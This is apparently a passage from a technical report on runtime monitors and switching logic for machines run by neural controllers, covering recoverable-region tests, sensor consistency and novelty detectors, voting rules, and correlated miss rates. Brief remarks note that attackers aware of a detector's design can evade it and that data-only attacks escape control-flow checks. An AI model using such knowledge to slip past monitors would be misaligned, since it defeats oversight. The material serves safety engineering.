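This is negative everywhere except at the balance point, so V always decreases. On the level set V = 1, the position stays within ±0.92 and the velocity within ±0.96, so every state inside it is within the limits. The detector only needs to calculate V and compare it with 1.

The test can cause unnecessary switches. A machine at rest at x₁ = 0.95 has V = 1.08 and would cause a switch, although the safe controller could still return it to the centre. This is the drawback of using a formula that is quick to evaluate. Wang and colleagues reduce unnecessary switches by preparing several safe controllers, each with its own region. The primary controller may then operate anywhere in the combined area, and the switching logic chooses a safe controller whose region contains the current state.

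The calculation must also allow for delay, because one bad command could carry the machine across the boundary before the next check. Phan and colleagues list three remedies. Designers can shrink the region by the distance the state could move in one time step, simulate one step before accepting each command, or calculate every state the machine could reach in one step and check them all.

#### The pendulum and rover experiments

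The instability index xᵀPx in the pendulum experiment is a Lyapunov function of this kind, with the boundary at 1. Nesti and colleagues chose P to make the region as large as possible. They acknowledge that a guarantee would require simulating one step ahead, but they omitted this step because computing time was limited and the region was already conservative. As a partial check, they sampled states on the boundary and varied the model's parameters by 5%. The safe controller recovered from every state they sampled, though they note that sampling can't rule out a state from which it would fail.

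The hardware was a single chip, with three processor cores for Linux and the neural network and one for the critical domain. The network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the team trained it entirely in simulation. In the experiment, someone pushed the real pendulum. The network's commands then drove it towards instability, the index reached the threshold, and the safe controller brought the pendulum back before the network resumed control. Calculating the index never took more than 0.4 microseconds in 10,000 samples. The experiment shows that the switch works on real hardware, but the team does not report how many pushes they tried or how often the pendulum recovered.

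For the rover, the team had no equations that covered sudden obstacles in a corridor, so they defined three zones by lidar distance. The speed limit was 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the inner zone, the rover had to stop completely, and a person had to approve the restart. To set the forward distances, the team commanded the rover to drive towards a wall at nearly its top speed of about 3 m/s and checked that it stopped in time. They tested this because the wheels slipped too much on the corridor floor for a simple calculation.

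The researchers made the side zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false trips. They justified this on the grounds that the neural network's output could not exceed 1 m/s. The safety margin therefore depends on a property of the untrusted controller, which an attacker could change. The simulated attack changed it by doubling the output to as much as 2 m/s. The rover weaved more and entered the outer zones several times, but the speed limits held and it finished the 20-metre course. This result is encouraging, but it does not show that the side zones would be large enough at 3 m/s.

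A recoverable-region test can catch many kinds of controller error, but it misses any fault that leaves the measured state looking normal, such as a sensor wrongly reporting a normal state. It also fails when the machine no longer behaves as the designers assumed.

### Physical faults that change the machine

In the Lyapunov example, suppose damage adds a force in the direction of motion that produces an extra acceleration of 1.5x₂. The rate of change of V becomes

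V̇ = −0.2x₁² + 0.3x₁x₂ + 1.3x₂²

At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.9, V is 0.89, so the test still classifies the state as recoverable. But V̇ is now positive, at about 1.05, and the machine moves towards the boundary even under the safe controller. The measurement is correct and the detector is working as designed, but the recoverable region it uses is the one for an undamaged machine.

RSimplex, the architecture by Wang and colleagues, gives this fault class its own detector. It describes the machine by

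ẋ = Ax + Bu + f

where x is the state, u is the command, and the matrices A and B form the model. The term f contains everything the model leaves out. In a healthy machine, f is small. If the wheels of a pendulum cart are damaged and friction rises, the change appears in f.

Rearranging gives f = ẋ − Ax − Bu. Calculating f directly would require differentiating a noisy measurement to get ẋ, which would amplify the noise, so the detector calculates a smoothed version of f that needs no differentiation. It raises a trigger when the result exceeds the largest value a healthy machine could produce in its recent states. The formula subtracts the effect of the actual command, Bu, so a bad command from the primary controller does not disturb the estimate.

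Wang and colleagues tested this uncertainty monitor and the recoverable-region test on a simulated aircraft's pitching motion. They injected physical faults by enlarging f, and a software fault by replacing the primary controller's commands with random ones.

| Injected fault | Uncertainty monitor | Recoverable-region test |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged disturbance, mostly at 30 Hz or below | Detected within 0.2 s in 99.9% of 5,000 runs | Would detect it only when the aircraft neared the boundary |
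| Enlarged disturbance at 150 Hz | Missed | Would detect it later, near the boundary |
| Random commands | Missed | Detected after 0.31 s in one run |

The monitor missed the 150 Hz disturbance because its smoothing filter removes most changes faster than about 16 Hz. It would detect more such faults with a faster filter. The monitor missed the random commands because they do not change the aircraft itself.

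The results support giving physical damage its own row and column in the coverage matrix. They also show that the region test can serve as a slower backup. This backup is useful only if the safe controller can cope with the damaged machine, so RSimplex uses one that estimates f and cancels most of its effect, and it shrinks the recoverable region to allow for the rest.

These results all come from simulation, with known limits on the size of f. Wang and colleagues also assumed that sensors and actuators never fail. Both detectors use the same measured state, so a faulty sensor could cause both to give wrong results at the same time.

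### Look-ahead simulation

A recoverable region can be hard to calculate for a machine with many state variables or a changing environment. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative that checks only the current state. The detector simulates what would happen if the safe controller took over now. If φ(t; x) is the simulated state after time t, starting from state x, the test requires two things:

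- φ(t; x) breaks no safety requirement at any time t from 0 to T.
- φ(T; x) is in a small set of states that the designers already know to be safe.

The second requirement makes a short simulation sufficient. A delivery robot can end its simulated manoeuvre stopped on the pavement, where it can stay indefinitely. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it can end by circling in clear airspace. If either requirement fails, the safe controller has to take over while it still has a workable manoeuvre, so the test needs a margin for delay, as a region test does.

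The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works this way when it projects its recovery manoeuvre over terrain data. Some other aircraft systems simulate several manoeuvres, and one system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine. A common rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre remains safe and then fly it. This reduces unnecessary interventions because the pilot keeps control while more than one manoeuvre is still safe.

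Designers can shorten the online simulation by computing a larger set of known safe end states offline. A smaller set takes less offline work but requires a longer simulation, which gives errors more time to grow. If the delivery robot's model overestimates its braking deceleration by 0.1 m/s², the predicted position is wrong by ½ × 0.1 × 1² = 0.05 m after one second and by 0.45 m after three. Designers also have to account for the gaps between time steps. At 1 m/s, a simulation with 50 ms steps checks the robot's position every 5 cm and could miss a narrow post unless the safety margin covers the gap.

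Simulating the safe controller shows whether recovery is still possible. The optional simulator in Biondi and colleagues' architecture simulates the primary controller instead. Phan and colleagues also simulate the primary controller, a neural controller, to decide when it may regain control. In two of their case studies, a pendulum and an artificial pancreas, the system simulates the neural controller for a number of steps and returns control to it only if none of those steps would cause another switch.

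A third version checks a predicted state. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system for an autonomous ship that predicts the vessel's next state by simulation. The system then uses a neural network to check whether that state resembles those in the network's training data.

Detection takes at least as long as the simulation, which has to finish well within the control cycle. The simulation cannot reveal a danger missing from its model. If the delivery robot's simulated street has no overturned trucks, a copy of the robot's neural network may drive through it perfectly and still misread a real overturned truck. The simulation also starts from the wrong state if a sensor reading is wrong.

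### Sensor consistency tests

Recoverable-region tests and simulations both need correct sensor readings. Nesti and colleagues recommend adding a detector for sensor faults to their rover but do not build one. A common type of detector predicts each reading from other evidence and checks whether the actual reading differs from the prediction by more than noise can explain.

The delivery robot can predict its position from its previous position and the rotation of its wheels. Let z be a measured coordinate, ẑ its prediction, and S the variance that the designers expect in the difference. If the errors in the sensor and the prediction are independent, S is the sum of their variances. For two coordinates whose differences are uncorrelated, the test calculates

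q = (z₁ − ẑ₁)²/S₁ + (z₂ − ẑ₂)²/S₂

Dividing by the variance lets designers combine measurements of different quality. A 20 cm difference counts for more from a sensor that is usually accurate to 5 cm than from one that is usually accurate to 50 cm. When differences are correlated, the general form is q = rᵀS⁻¹r, where r is the vector of differences and S is their covariance matrix.

If the system is healthy and the errors follow a normal distribution, q follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measurements. Designers can then choose a false trip rate and read the threshold from a table. With two measurements they don't even need a table, because the probability that q exceeds a threshold c is e^(−c/2). For a false trip probability α per test, the threshold is

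c = −2 ln α

Suppose the variance along the pavement is 0.0036 m² for the prediction and 0.0064 m² for the sensor. Their sum is S₁ = 0.01 m², a standard deviation of 10 cm. Across the pavement, the combined variance is S₂ = 0.0025 m², a standard deviation of 5 cm. If a reading differs from its prediction by 25 cm along the pavement and 15 cm across it, then

q = 0.25²/0.01 + 0.15²/0.0025 = 6.25 + 9 = 15.25

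With α = 0.001, the threshold is 13.8 and the detector raises a trigger. Neither difference would be enough on its own.

With a false trip probability of 0.001 per reading, the robot would have 36 false trips an hour because it tests ten readings a second. To reduce that to one per 1,000 hours, the designers would need a threshold of about 34.8, and the reading in the example would no longer cause a trip. They could instead keep the lower threshold and require several readings in a row to exceed it, but this would delay detection. These false trip calculations are unreliable if the real errors include extreme values more often than a normal distribution predicts.

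The robot's prediction method matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the position sensor freezes while the robot moves at 1 m/s. If the robot predicts its position from the wheels alone, starting from the last good reading, the gap between the predicted and measured positions grows by 10 cm with each new reading. After four readings q is about 16, so detection takes 0.4 seconds.

But many navigation programs correct their estimate after every reading, which can hide the fault. With the variances above, such a program would typically move its estimate 36% of the way towards each new reading, so the estimate follows the frozen sensor. The gap levels off at about 28 cm and q at 7.7, which is below the threshold. Slow drift is even harder to detect. If the sensor drifts by 1 mm per reading, it is wrong by 60 cm after a minute, but the gap between prediction and reading never exceeds 3 mm.

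A consistency test cannot detect an error that is in both the reading and its prediction. To detect such an error, the robot needs a prediction that the suspect sensor has not influenced, such as one from the wheels alone over a longer period. The uncertainty monitor in RSimplex is also a consistency test, but its threshold comes from a fixed limit on healthy behaviour instead of a probability distribution. Either kind of test can show that the measurements and the model disagree, but it takes more evidence to tell whether the sensor, the wheels or the model is wrong.

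### Novelty detection for neural networks

No equation predicts the correct interpretation of a street scene, so designers often check whether the scene resembles the network's training data. This is called novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection. One family of methods measures the distance between a new input and typical training inputs.

A common choice, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how features vary together. The designers pass the training images through the neural network and record the activity in one of its layers as a list of numbers z for each image. They calculate the average μ of these lists and their covariance matrix Σ. For each new image, the detector calculates

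D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is the same formula as in the sensor test, with the training average in place of the prediction. In a small example with two features, let each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The formula then becomes

D² = (z₁² − 1.6·z₁z₂ + z₂²)/0.36

Images with features (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the first has D² = 2.5 and the second has D² = 22.5. The two features are usually high or low together in the training images, so a high value with a low one is unusual.

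Network features rarely follow a normal distribution, so designers usually set the threshold by experiment. They calculate D² for ordinary images that they kept out of training, and choose the value that only 1% of these images exceed. At ten images a second, the delivery robot would still have 360 false trips an hour.

#### Weak evidence from a single image

Recent tests suggest that detection from one image can be poor when the threshold is set to flag few ordinary images. *TERMon* (2026) describes a hardware monitor that checks whether several statistics of a network's inputs and activity stay within their normal ranges. In a test with a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the monitor flagged 13.6% of unfamiliar images, which showed house numbers, and 1.03% of ordinary ones. It detected changes in contrast more easily, because these mainly affect one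 statistic that it measures.

A detector this weak may still help if the unfamiliar conditions last. Suppose the robot triggers when the monitor flags at least six of 100 successive images. If the flags were independent, about 0.06% of groups of ordinary images would cause a false trigger, and more than 99% of groups of unfamiliar images would cause a correct one. Both figures are too optimistic, because successive camera images are very similar and flags tend to cluster. Collecting 100 images also takes ten seconds, during which the robot could travel ten metres. This delay might be acceptable for gradually thickening fog but not for a child stepping onto the pavement.

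Detectors can also miss deliberate attacks. *TERMon* tests two standard attacks that make small changes to an image so that a network misreads it, and the monitor could not reliably detect either from single images. An attacker who knows how the detector works can also design the changes to evade it.

#### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Networks can produce dangerous wrong outputs on familiar images too, so a better detector of unfamiliar images would solve only part of the problem. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging detectors by how many of the network's errors they find. They report that the leading system on ImageNet, a large image collection, labelled close to 91% of test images correctly. It therefore got roughly 9% wrong, even though the test images came from the same source as the training images.

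*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats unfamiliar inputs and inputs beyond the model's abilities as separate detection targets, and describes unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error.

Suppose the delivery robot processes 900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones, and its network misreads 9 of the familiar images and 20 of the unfamiliar ones. A perfect novelty detector would flag exactly the 100 unfamiliar images. It would catch 20 of the 29 errors and miss the other 9 (31%), and 80 of its 100 triggers would interrupt the robot when the network had read the image correctly. The robot's coverage matrix has a row for misread unfamiliar scenes but none for misread familiar ones, so the matrix's total would not include the 9 missed errors.

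Existing methods do not detect unfamiliarity perfectly either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that distance-based methods test whether an input produces unusual features, but training never required the network to produce such features for unfamiliar objects. If an unfamiliar object produces ordinary features, no distance threshold can separate it from a familiar one. The paper calls these errors irreducible, and they limit how much designers can improve detection by adjusting the threshold.

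*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes a more direct way to find wrong outputs. The monitor checks the objects that a network reports for implausible sizes and positions, labels that change from one image to the next, and sudden disappearances. This can detect errors on familiar images, but it misses errors that are plausible and stay the same across images. For example, if the network never detects a pedestrian, the monitor has no reported object to check.

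Nesti and colleagues list novelty detection, uncertainty estimates and defences against adversarial images as possible additions to their architecture, but both the 2025 preprint and the 2026 journal version leave these methods to future work. The pendulum and rover experiments therefore test detectors of the machine's state and provide no miss rates for detectors of the network's behaviour.

### Control-flow integrity and crash detection

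Control-flow integrity looks for signs of an intruder in the order in which a program runs its instructions.

Before the program runs, engineers analyse its code and list the valid destinations of each jump. While it runs, the detector checks every jump whose destination is not fixed in the code against this list. It also keeps a protected record of where each function should return. If an intruder overwrites a return address to start other code, the address will not match the record.

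The test is exact, so it has no numerical threshold, but its quality depends on the list of permitted jumps. If the list leaves out a legitimate jump, for example into a component that the program loads later, the detector raises a false trip. If the list allows too many destinations, an intruder may be able to build an attack entirely from permitted jumps. A check before each jump can stop the program before any of the intruder's code runs. If a separate monitor examines a log of jumps instead, detection takes as long as the interval between examinations.

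Crash detection is simpler. The hypervisor can detect that an operating system has stopped or caused a fatal error. Programs can also send regular signals, called heartbeats, to show that they are running. If the delivery robot's control program sends one every 100 ms, a detector that waits for three missed heartbeats can take up to about 300 ms to notice a crash. A longer wait reduces false trips from brief delays. If a separate part of the program sends the heartbeats, they may continue after the part that calculates commands has stopped.

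In Nesti and colleagues' architecture, the hypervisor can shut down a domain that behaves abnormally and restore a trusted backup. The detector runs outside that domain, so malicious software inside cannot easily disable it. The hypervisor also has built-in control-flow integrity, but the journal version does not describe the implementation or report tests of how well it detects attacks.

Neither technique can detect an attack that changes only data. The rover's simulated attack, for example, changed only a multiplier that the control program was designed to receive, so the program ran normally and made no forbidden jumps. Control-flow integrity would have detected no violation, and a watchdog would have detected no late commands. The lidar zones limited the speed because they checked how it affected the rover's safety.

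## Combining the triggers into one switching decision

Several detectors may raise triggers at different times, but only one controller can be in control at a time. The switching logic can switch on any trigger, require several detectors to agree, follow the detector that is most trustworthy at the moment, or respond to different triggers in different ways. Specialised detectors each cover their own fault class, so each must be able to cause a response on its own. Voting and selection suit detectors that measure the same quantity, because they can replace one another.

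### Switching on any trigger

In the architecture of Biondi and colleagues, each detector can trigger the switch on its own. A fault therefore goes undetected only if every detector misses it, so adding a detector can't raise the miss rate. All the triggers still pass through one switching logic to one safe controller, so a defect in either affects every fault class.

The drawback is that false trips accumulate. Let aᵢ be the probability that detector i trips falsely at least once in an hour. The probability that it does not is 1 − aᵢ. If false trips are independent between detectors, the probability that none of them trips falsely is the product of these terms, so

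P(at least one false trip) = 1 − product over detectors of (1 − aᵢ)

Suppose each of the delivery robot's four detectors trips falsely once per 1,000 hours. The formula gives 1 − 0.999⁴ = 0.003994, or about four false trips per 1,000 hours. Assuming independence is much safer here than for misses, because dependence can raise the probability to at most 0.004, the sum of the four. If all four detectors always tripped falsely together, the robot would have only one false trip per 1,000 hours.

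The robot has 36 real faults per 10,000 hours, and its detectors miss 0.36 of them. Over the same period the detectors trip falsely 40 times, so more than half of the switches are unnecessary.

To allow the whole robot only one false trip per 1,000 hours, the designers could limit each detector to one per 4,000 hours. The threshold of the position sensor's consistency test would then rise from 34.8 to 37.6. If the sensor froze at 1 m/s, the test would need seven readings to detect it instead of six, adding 0.1 seconds. The same limit could weaken a novelty detector for images far more, because its scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap.

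These limits must all refer to the same period. The consistency test's false trip probability applies to a single reading, but *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) limits the probability of a false alarm over a whole run, up to a fixed maximum length. Its monitor checks a learned certificate, a function meant to show that a machine will stay out of unsafe states. In simulations with valid certificates, the alarm rate stayed below the limit even for the starting state with the most alarms. Four detectors, each limited to a false alarm probability of α/4 per run, would together stay within α per run.

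*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested the any-trigger rule on two detectors for robot arms. One scores the current camera images for signs of failure. The other predicts the result of the robot's next movements and scores the prediction. In failed runs with a neural controller called OpenVLA, the first alarm came on average 33% of the way through when either detector could raise it. The detectors' separate averages were 45% and 41%, counting a missed failure as 100%.

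The effect on accuracy was less consistent. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. For OpenVLA, the pair scored 0.770, while the separate detectors scored 0.744 and 0.764. For another controller and set of tasks, the pair scored 0.785, lower than the separate detectors' 0.795 and 0.792, because the extra false alarms slightly outweighed the extra detections. These differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The pair is also less diverse than it may seem, because both detectors use the same trained component to calculate their scores.

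### What false trips cost

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms a detector can raise before it does more harm than good. They studied simulated robot arms that stop and start the task again after an alarm. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, while stopping a good attempt wastes it. The two effects balance when the share of successful attempts that get a false alarm is

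f* = p/(1 − p) × S/E

Here p is the share of attempts that would fail, S is the average saving per failed attempt, and E is the average extra loss from a false alarm. For a detector that triggers when the arm stops making progress, p was 13.7%, and in units of one reset, S was about 0.079 and E about 1.24. The break-even false alarm rate was therefore only 1.0%. The detector's actual rate was 7.25%, so using it was worse than never intervening. Even an ideal detector that identified every failure at the first step would have broken even at a false alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% in the two main test conditions.

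These figures apply to tasks in which failure only wastes time, because every failure in the study was a simulated robot running out of time. If a failure can injure someone, S is much larger and designers can justify many more false trips.

People who deal with a detector's false trips may still judge it by the time they lose. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also set each threshold to minimise cost on one set of runs and then tested it on another. In five of eight combinations of detector and response, the chosen threshold produced no alarms. An operator who turns off an annoying detector makes the same choice, without necessarily counting the rare accidents it would have prevented. The F-16's designers feared that pilots would do this, and there is documentation that the rover's designers loosened its thresholds, by making the side zones smaller, to avoid false trips.

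Suppose the delivery robot's operators disable the scene detector. They avoid ten false trips per 10,000 hours, but undetected faults rise from 0.36 to 10.26 because no other detector detects misread scenes. If the robot's log records only that it stopped, the operators can't tell which detector causes the most false trips and may make them all less sensitive. Recording the source of each trigger would let them repair or retune the detector at fault.

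### Requiring several detectors to agree

Voting reduces false trips without changing the detectors' thresholds. Engineers in the process industries write 2oo3 for a system that shuts down when two out of three devices trip. A k-out-of-n system trips falsely only if at least k detectors trip falsely together. It misses a fault if at least n − k + 1 detectors miss it, because fewer than k then remain to detect it.

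The following figures are based on the assumption that each detector misses 1% of faults and has a 0.1% chance of a false trip in a given period, and that misses and false trips are each independent across detectors.

| Rule | Miss rate | False trip probability |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1oo2 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 2oo2 | 1.99% | 0.0001% |
| 2oo3 | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

The 2oo2 rule almost eliminates false trips but nearly doubles the miss rate, since either detector can block the response. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, warns that managers may prefer 2oo2 to 2oo3 for its lower cost and lower false trip rate without realising that it raises the miss rate. An article in the Q2 2024 issue of PTQ, a refining industry journal, explains that 2oo3 produces fewer misses and fewer false trips than a single device. It is no better than 1oo2 at avoiding misses or than 2oo2 at avoiding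 false trips.

These benefits depend on the detectors being able to report the same fault. *Automatic Generation of RAMS Analyses from Model-based Functional Descriptions using UML* (2020) analyses three fire detectors that meet this condition because they respond to the same infrared signal. With 2oo3 voting, the system misses a fire if two detectors miss the signal, and it raises a false alarm if two wrongly report a fire.

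The delivery robot's four detectors don't meet this condition. If the designers required two of the four to agree, a false switch would need two false trips in the same hour, which has a chance of about 6 × 0.001², or six in a million. The chance would be even smaller if the triggers had to arrive within a few seconds of each other. But only one detector can report each fault class, so a real fault would never trip a second detector, and all 36 faults per 10,000 hours would go undetected.

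Designers can instead vote among detectors for the same fault class and switch when any class triggers. Suppose they replace the robot's position detector with three detectors for frozen position readings under a 2oo3 rule. If their misses are independent, undetected frozen sensors fall from 0.05 to about 0.0015 per 10,000 hours, and the robot's false trips fall from about four to about three per 1,000 hours. Any of the other three detectors can still stop the robot on its own.

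### Selecting the most trustworthy detector

A selector follows one detector at a time, which is useful when several detectors estimate the same quantity with varying quality. Collins Aerospace used this rule in a 2020 demonstration based on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A neural network estimated the position of a taxiway or runway centre line from camera images and guided the aircraft's steering. For safety, the aircraft had to stay on the pavement and avoid unnecessary stops on the runway.

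As Cofer explains in his slides on the demonstration, three monitors estimated the aircraft's cross-track error, its sideways distance from the centre line.

| Monitor | How it estimates cross-track error | When the selector uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up velocity over time | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the centre line from edges and patterns in images | GPS is unavailable or has a larger error |
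| Inertial | Adds up acceleration to get velocity, then position | GPS and vision are both unavailable |

This order makes sense because errors grow at different rates. After a minute, a constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s produces a position error of 3 m, while a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces one of 18 m. The vision monitor doesn't accumulate errors in this way, and its estimate could reset the GPS monitor's position. The inertial monitor started from the best GPS or vision estimate.

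The selector continually chose the monitor with the highest confidence. The contingency manager used that monitor's estimate to command normal speed, slow speed or a halt, based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the neural network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data. The system used this check to decide when to resume after a temporary slow or halt command.

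The team trained the network badly to provoke errors. In one run, the network had been trained only on morning images and the aircraft taxied at four in the afternoon. In another, it had been trained only on afternoon images and the aircraft taxied at noon. The monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both runs. Cofer's slides give no miss or false trip rates, so the demonstration shows that the arrangement can work but not how reliable it is.

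The GPS, vision and inertial monitors measure the same quantity in different ways, so any of them can detect an aircraft drifting off the centre line, whatever the cause. If the GPS monitor fails, the others still cover the same faults, perhaps less accurately. But if the delivery robot's timing detector fails, no other detector can report late outputs. Using a selector with the robot's detectors would be dangerous because it could follow the timing detector when that detector reported with high confidence that outputs were on time, and ignore a correct trigger from the scene detector.

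Selection also depends on accurate confidence estimates. Suppose the GPS monitor reports an error of 0.2 m from the centre line with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, while the vision monitor reports 2.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The selector follows GPS and the aircraft continues at normal speed, even if the vision monitor is right. A consistency test could catch the disagreement. The test statistic is q = 2.3²/(0.3² + 0.5²) = 15.6, which exceeds the threshold of 10.8 for one measurement and a false trip probability of 0.001. The test would be weaker if the vision monitor had recently reset the GPS position, because the two estimates could then share an error.

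Fenn and colleagues warn that machine learning can produce wrong answers with high confidence, which undermines any rule based on stated uncertainty. They also note that switching logic for many detectors and fallback controllers may have to decide under uncertainty. It can then become as hard to assure as the primary controller. Collins Aerospace reduced this problem by generating the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software follows them. The proofs don't establish that the confidence values are correct.

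### Giving triggers different responses

The slow command in the taxiing demonstration shows that a trigger doesn't always have to cause a full stop. Ancel (2024) describes an architecture for NASA flight tests that prepares responses for each type of hazard, including loss of navigation, loss of the control link, obstacles and loss of control of the aircraft. A separate function tracks which autopilot mode changes are available, ranks the options, and starts a manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot.

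The delivery robot's designers could choose the following responses.

| Trigger | Response | Condition for returning control |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Brake to a halt | Ten seconds of punctual outputs |
| Scene | Slow to 0.3 m/s, then halt if the trigger persists | Ten seconds of familiar images |
| Position | Brake to a halt | Readings change correctly during a short test movement |
| Intrusion | Brake to a halt and disconnect the network | Restored software and a person's approval |

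At 0.3 m/s, the robot needs about 2 cm to brake, compared with 25 cm at 1 m/s. Slowing down therefore reduces risk with little disruption, which suits weak evidence such as a few unusual images. It would be a poor response to an intrusion, because the intruder could keep steering the robot.

If two detectors trigger at once, the robot can apply the more restrictive response. Aircraft need a more careful ranking of responses because they can't simply stop. An aircraft that loses its control link might need to fly home, but if a nearby obstacle requires it to turn away from that route, it should avoid the obstacle first.

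Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues provide some evidence that the response matters as much as the detector. When the same alarms started a short recovery movement instead of a full reset, the extra loss fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. But in the two main test conditions, they could not show that any real detector led to a lower loss than never intervening.

### Hysteresis, latching and returning control

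The gap between the pendulum's two thresholds is an example of hysteresis. Without such a gap, the delivery robot would switch when an obstacle is closer than 0.58 m and return control when it is farther away. If the true distance is 0.58 m and the readings vary by 2 cm, the robot could switch several times a second. Setting a larger distance for returning control, such as 0.80 m, prevents this. Designers can also require the reading to stay beyond that distance for several seconds before control returns.

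A latch keeps the safe controller active until someone resets it. Latching is sensible after an intrusion, since quiet behaviour doesn't prove that the intruder has gone. But it also means that a person has to restart the robot after every false trip, which would happen about four times a day in a fleet of 100 robots that each work ten hours a day.

Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) observe in *Dynamic Simplex* that most designs of this kind switch only one way, so the machine stays with the safe controller after the danger has passed. They propose separate rules for each direction. A simulated car decides whether to leave the primary controller by using a fast neural network that estimates speed and collision risk under both controllers. It decides whether to return by simulating many possible futures, including changes in weather, traffic and sensor condition. This calculation is slower,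 which is acceptable because the safe controller is already driving.

Both rules give each controller a score:

score = α₁ × speed − α₂ × collision risk − α₃ × switching penalty

The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ set the importance of each term. The switching penalty grows with the number of previous switches, but Luo and colleagues apply it only to the switch back to the primary controller, because discouraging the switch to the safe controller could cause an accident. They report fewer collisions and better performance than existing alternatives in simulated city driving. The decision to switch to the safe controller still weighs speed against collision risk, so a high weight on speed could keep the primary controller in charge when it is dangerous. Luo and colleagues assume that real applications will add verified conditions that force this switch.

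The safe controller can also remove the evidence that a return rule needs. Once the delivery robot stops, its position should stay constant, so the position detector can't distinguish a frozen sensor from a working one. If the detector cleared its trigger when the wheels stopped, the robot would repeatedly start, detect the fault and stop. The short test movement in the table avoids this, provided that another sensor confirms the path is clear. Similarly, a robot that has halted in front of an unfamiliar object may keep detecting it until a person intervenes.

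### The time from fault to safe state

A correct trigger is useless if the safe controller can no longer prevent harm. The designers have to add up every delay:

time to produce evidence + time to detect it + time to decide and switch + time to reach a safe state < time until harm

Suppose the delivery robot needs 50 ms to switch and apply its brakes. At 1 m/s, it then needs 0.25 m to stop. With the detection times from the previous section, the total distances are as follows.

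| Fault | Detection time | Distance until the robot stops |
|---|---|---|
| Network crashes just after replying | 0.195 s | 0.50 m |
| Position sensor freezes, with a threshold of 34.8 | 0.6 s | 0.90 m |
| Unfamiliar scene, with 100 images collected | 10 s | 10.3 m |

The combination rule can add to these times. If three detectors of the same fault trigger after 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5 seconds, the any-trigger rule responds after 0.2 seconds, 2oo3 after 0.4, and a rule requiring all three after 1.5. Waiting for evidence often takes much longer than calculating a score. Liu and colleagues' image detector runs in about 10 ms, and their prediction adds about 14 ms to the controller's calculation. The first alarm may still come a third of the way through a failed run.

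Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested how late a response could begin and still succeed. They saved the simulated robot's state at regular intervals, restored each state several times, and let the robot either continue or make the recovery movement. Of one controller's 66 failed attempts, only 14 contained a saved state from which continuing had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. When the robot could also use the recovery movement, the number rose to 34. The last such state came at a median of step 64 out of 220, while the progress detector's alarms came at step 133 on average.

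Late alarms don't necessarily mean that a detector is worse than chance. In the tests with this controller, even alarms at random times came too late in about 73% of the failures that had a recoverable state. The recovery movement also did worse than continuing in some conditions. With the controller weakened by noise added to its movements, 50 of 51 failures were recoverable by continuing, but only 43 of 51 were recoverable with the recovery movement. A detector's time limit therefore has to come from tests with the response it will trigger.

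## Calculating how often detectors miss the same fault

The miss rates for voting in the previous section hold only if detectors miss faults independently. When they don't, the designer needs the joint miss rate, the share of faults that every detector misses. For two detectors, it depends on their separate miss rates and on phi, the correlation between their misses.

### The joint miss rate formula

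Give each detector a score of 1 when it misses a fault and 0 when it reports it, and call the two scores A and B. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂, A has an average of p₁ and a variance of p₁(1 − p₁), because A² equals A when A can only be 0 or 1. Likewise, B has an average of p₂ and a variance of p₂(1 − p₂). The product AB is 1 only when both detectors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of A and B is therefore

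covariance = P(both miss) − p₁p₂

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives phi (φ). Rearranging then gives

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the joint miss rate under independence, and the other term adjusts it for correlation. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of faults and φ is 0.3. The joint miss rate is then 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099 = 0.00307, or 0.307%, which is about 31 times the independent rate of 0.01%. The second detector misses about 31% of the faults that the first one missed, compared with 1% of all faults.

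| φ between two detectors that each miss 1% | Joint miss rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0101 (the minimum) | 0% | No joint misses |
| 0 | 0.01% | The same |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2 times higher |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | 11 times higher |
| 0.3 | 0.307% | 31 times higher |
| 1 | 1% | 100 times higher |

A correlation (φ) of 0.01 would be negligible in most statistical work, but here it doubles the joint miss rate. Even in the best case, where the detectors never miss the same fault, φ is only slightly below zero.

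A weaker second detector can be the better choice if its misses are independent of the first detector's. If it misses 10% of faults, the joint miss rate is 1% × 10% = 0.1%, about a third of the rate for the correlated pair. This advantage disappears once φ between the first detector and the weaker one reaches only about 0.07.

The same value of φ can mean different things for different pairs. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, which measures such correlations between monitors for AI agents, gives the largest value φ can take when p₁ is the smaller miss rate:

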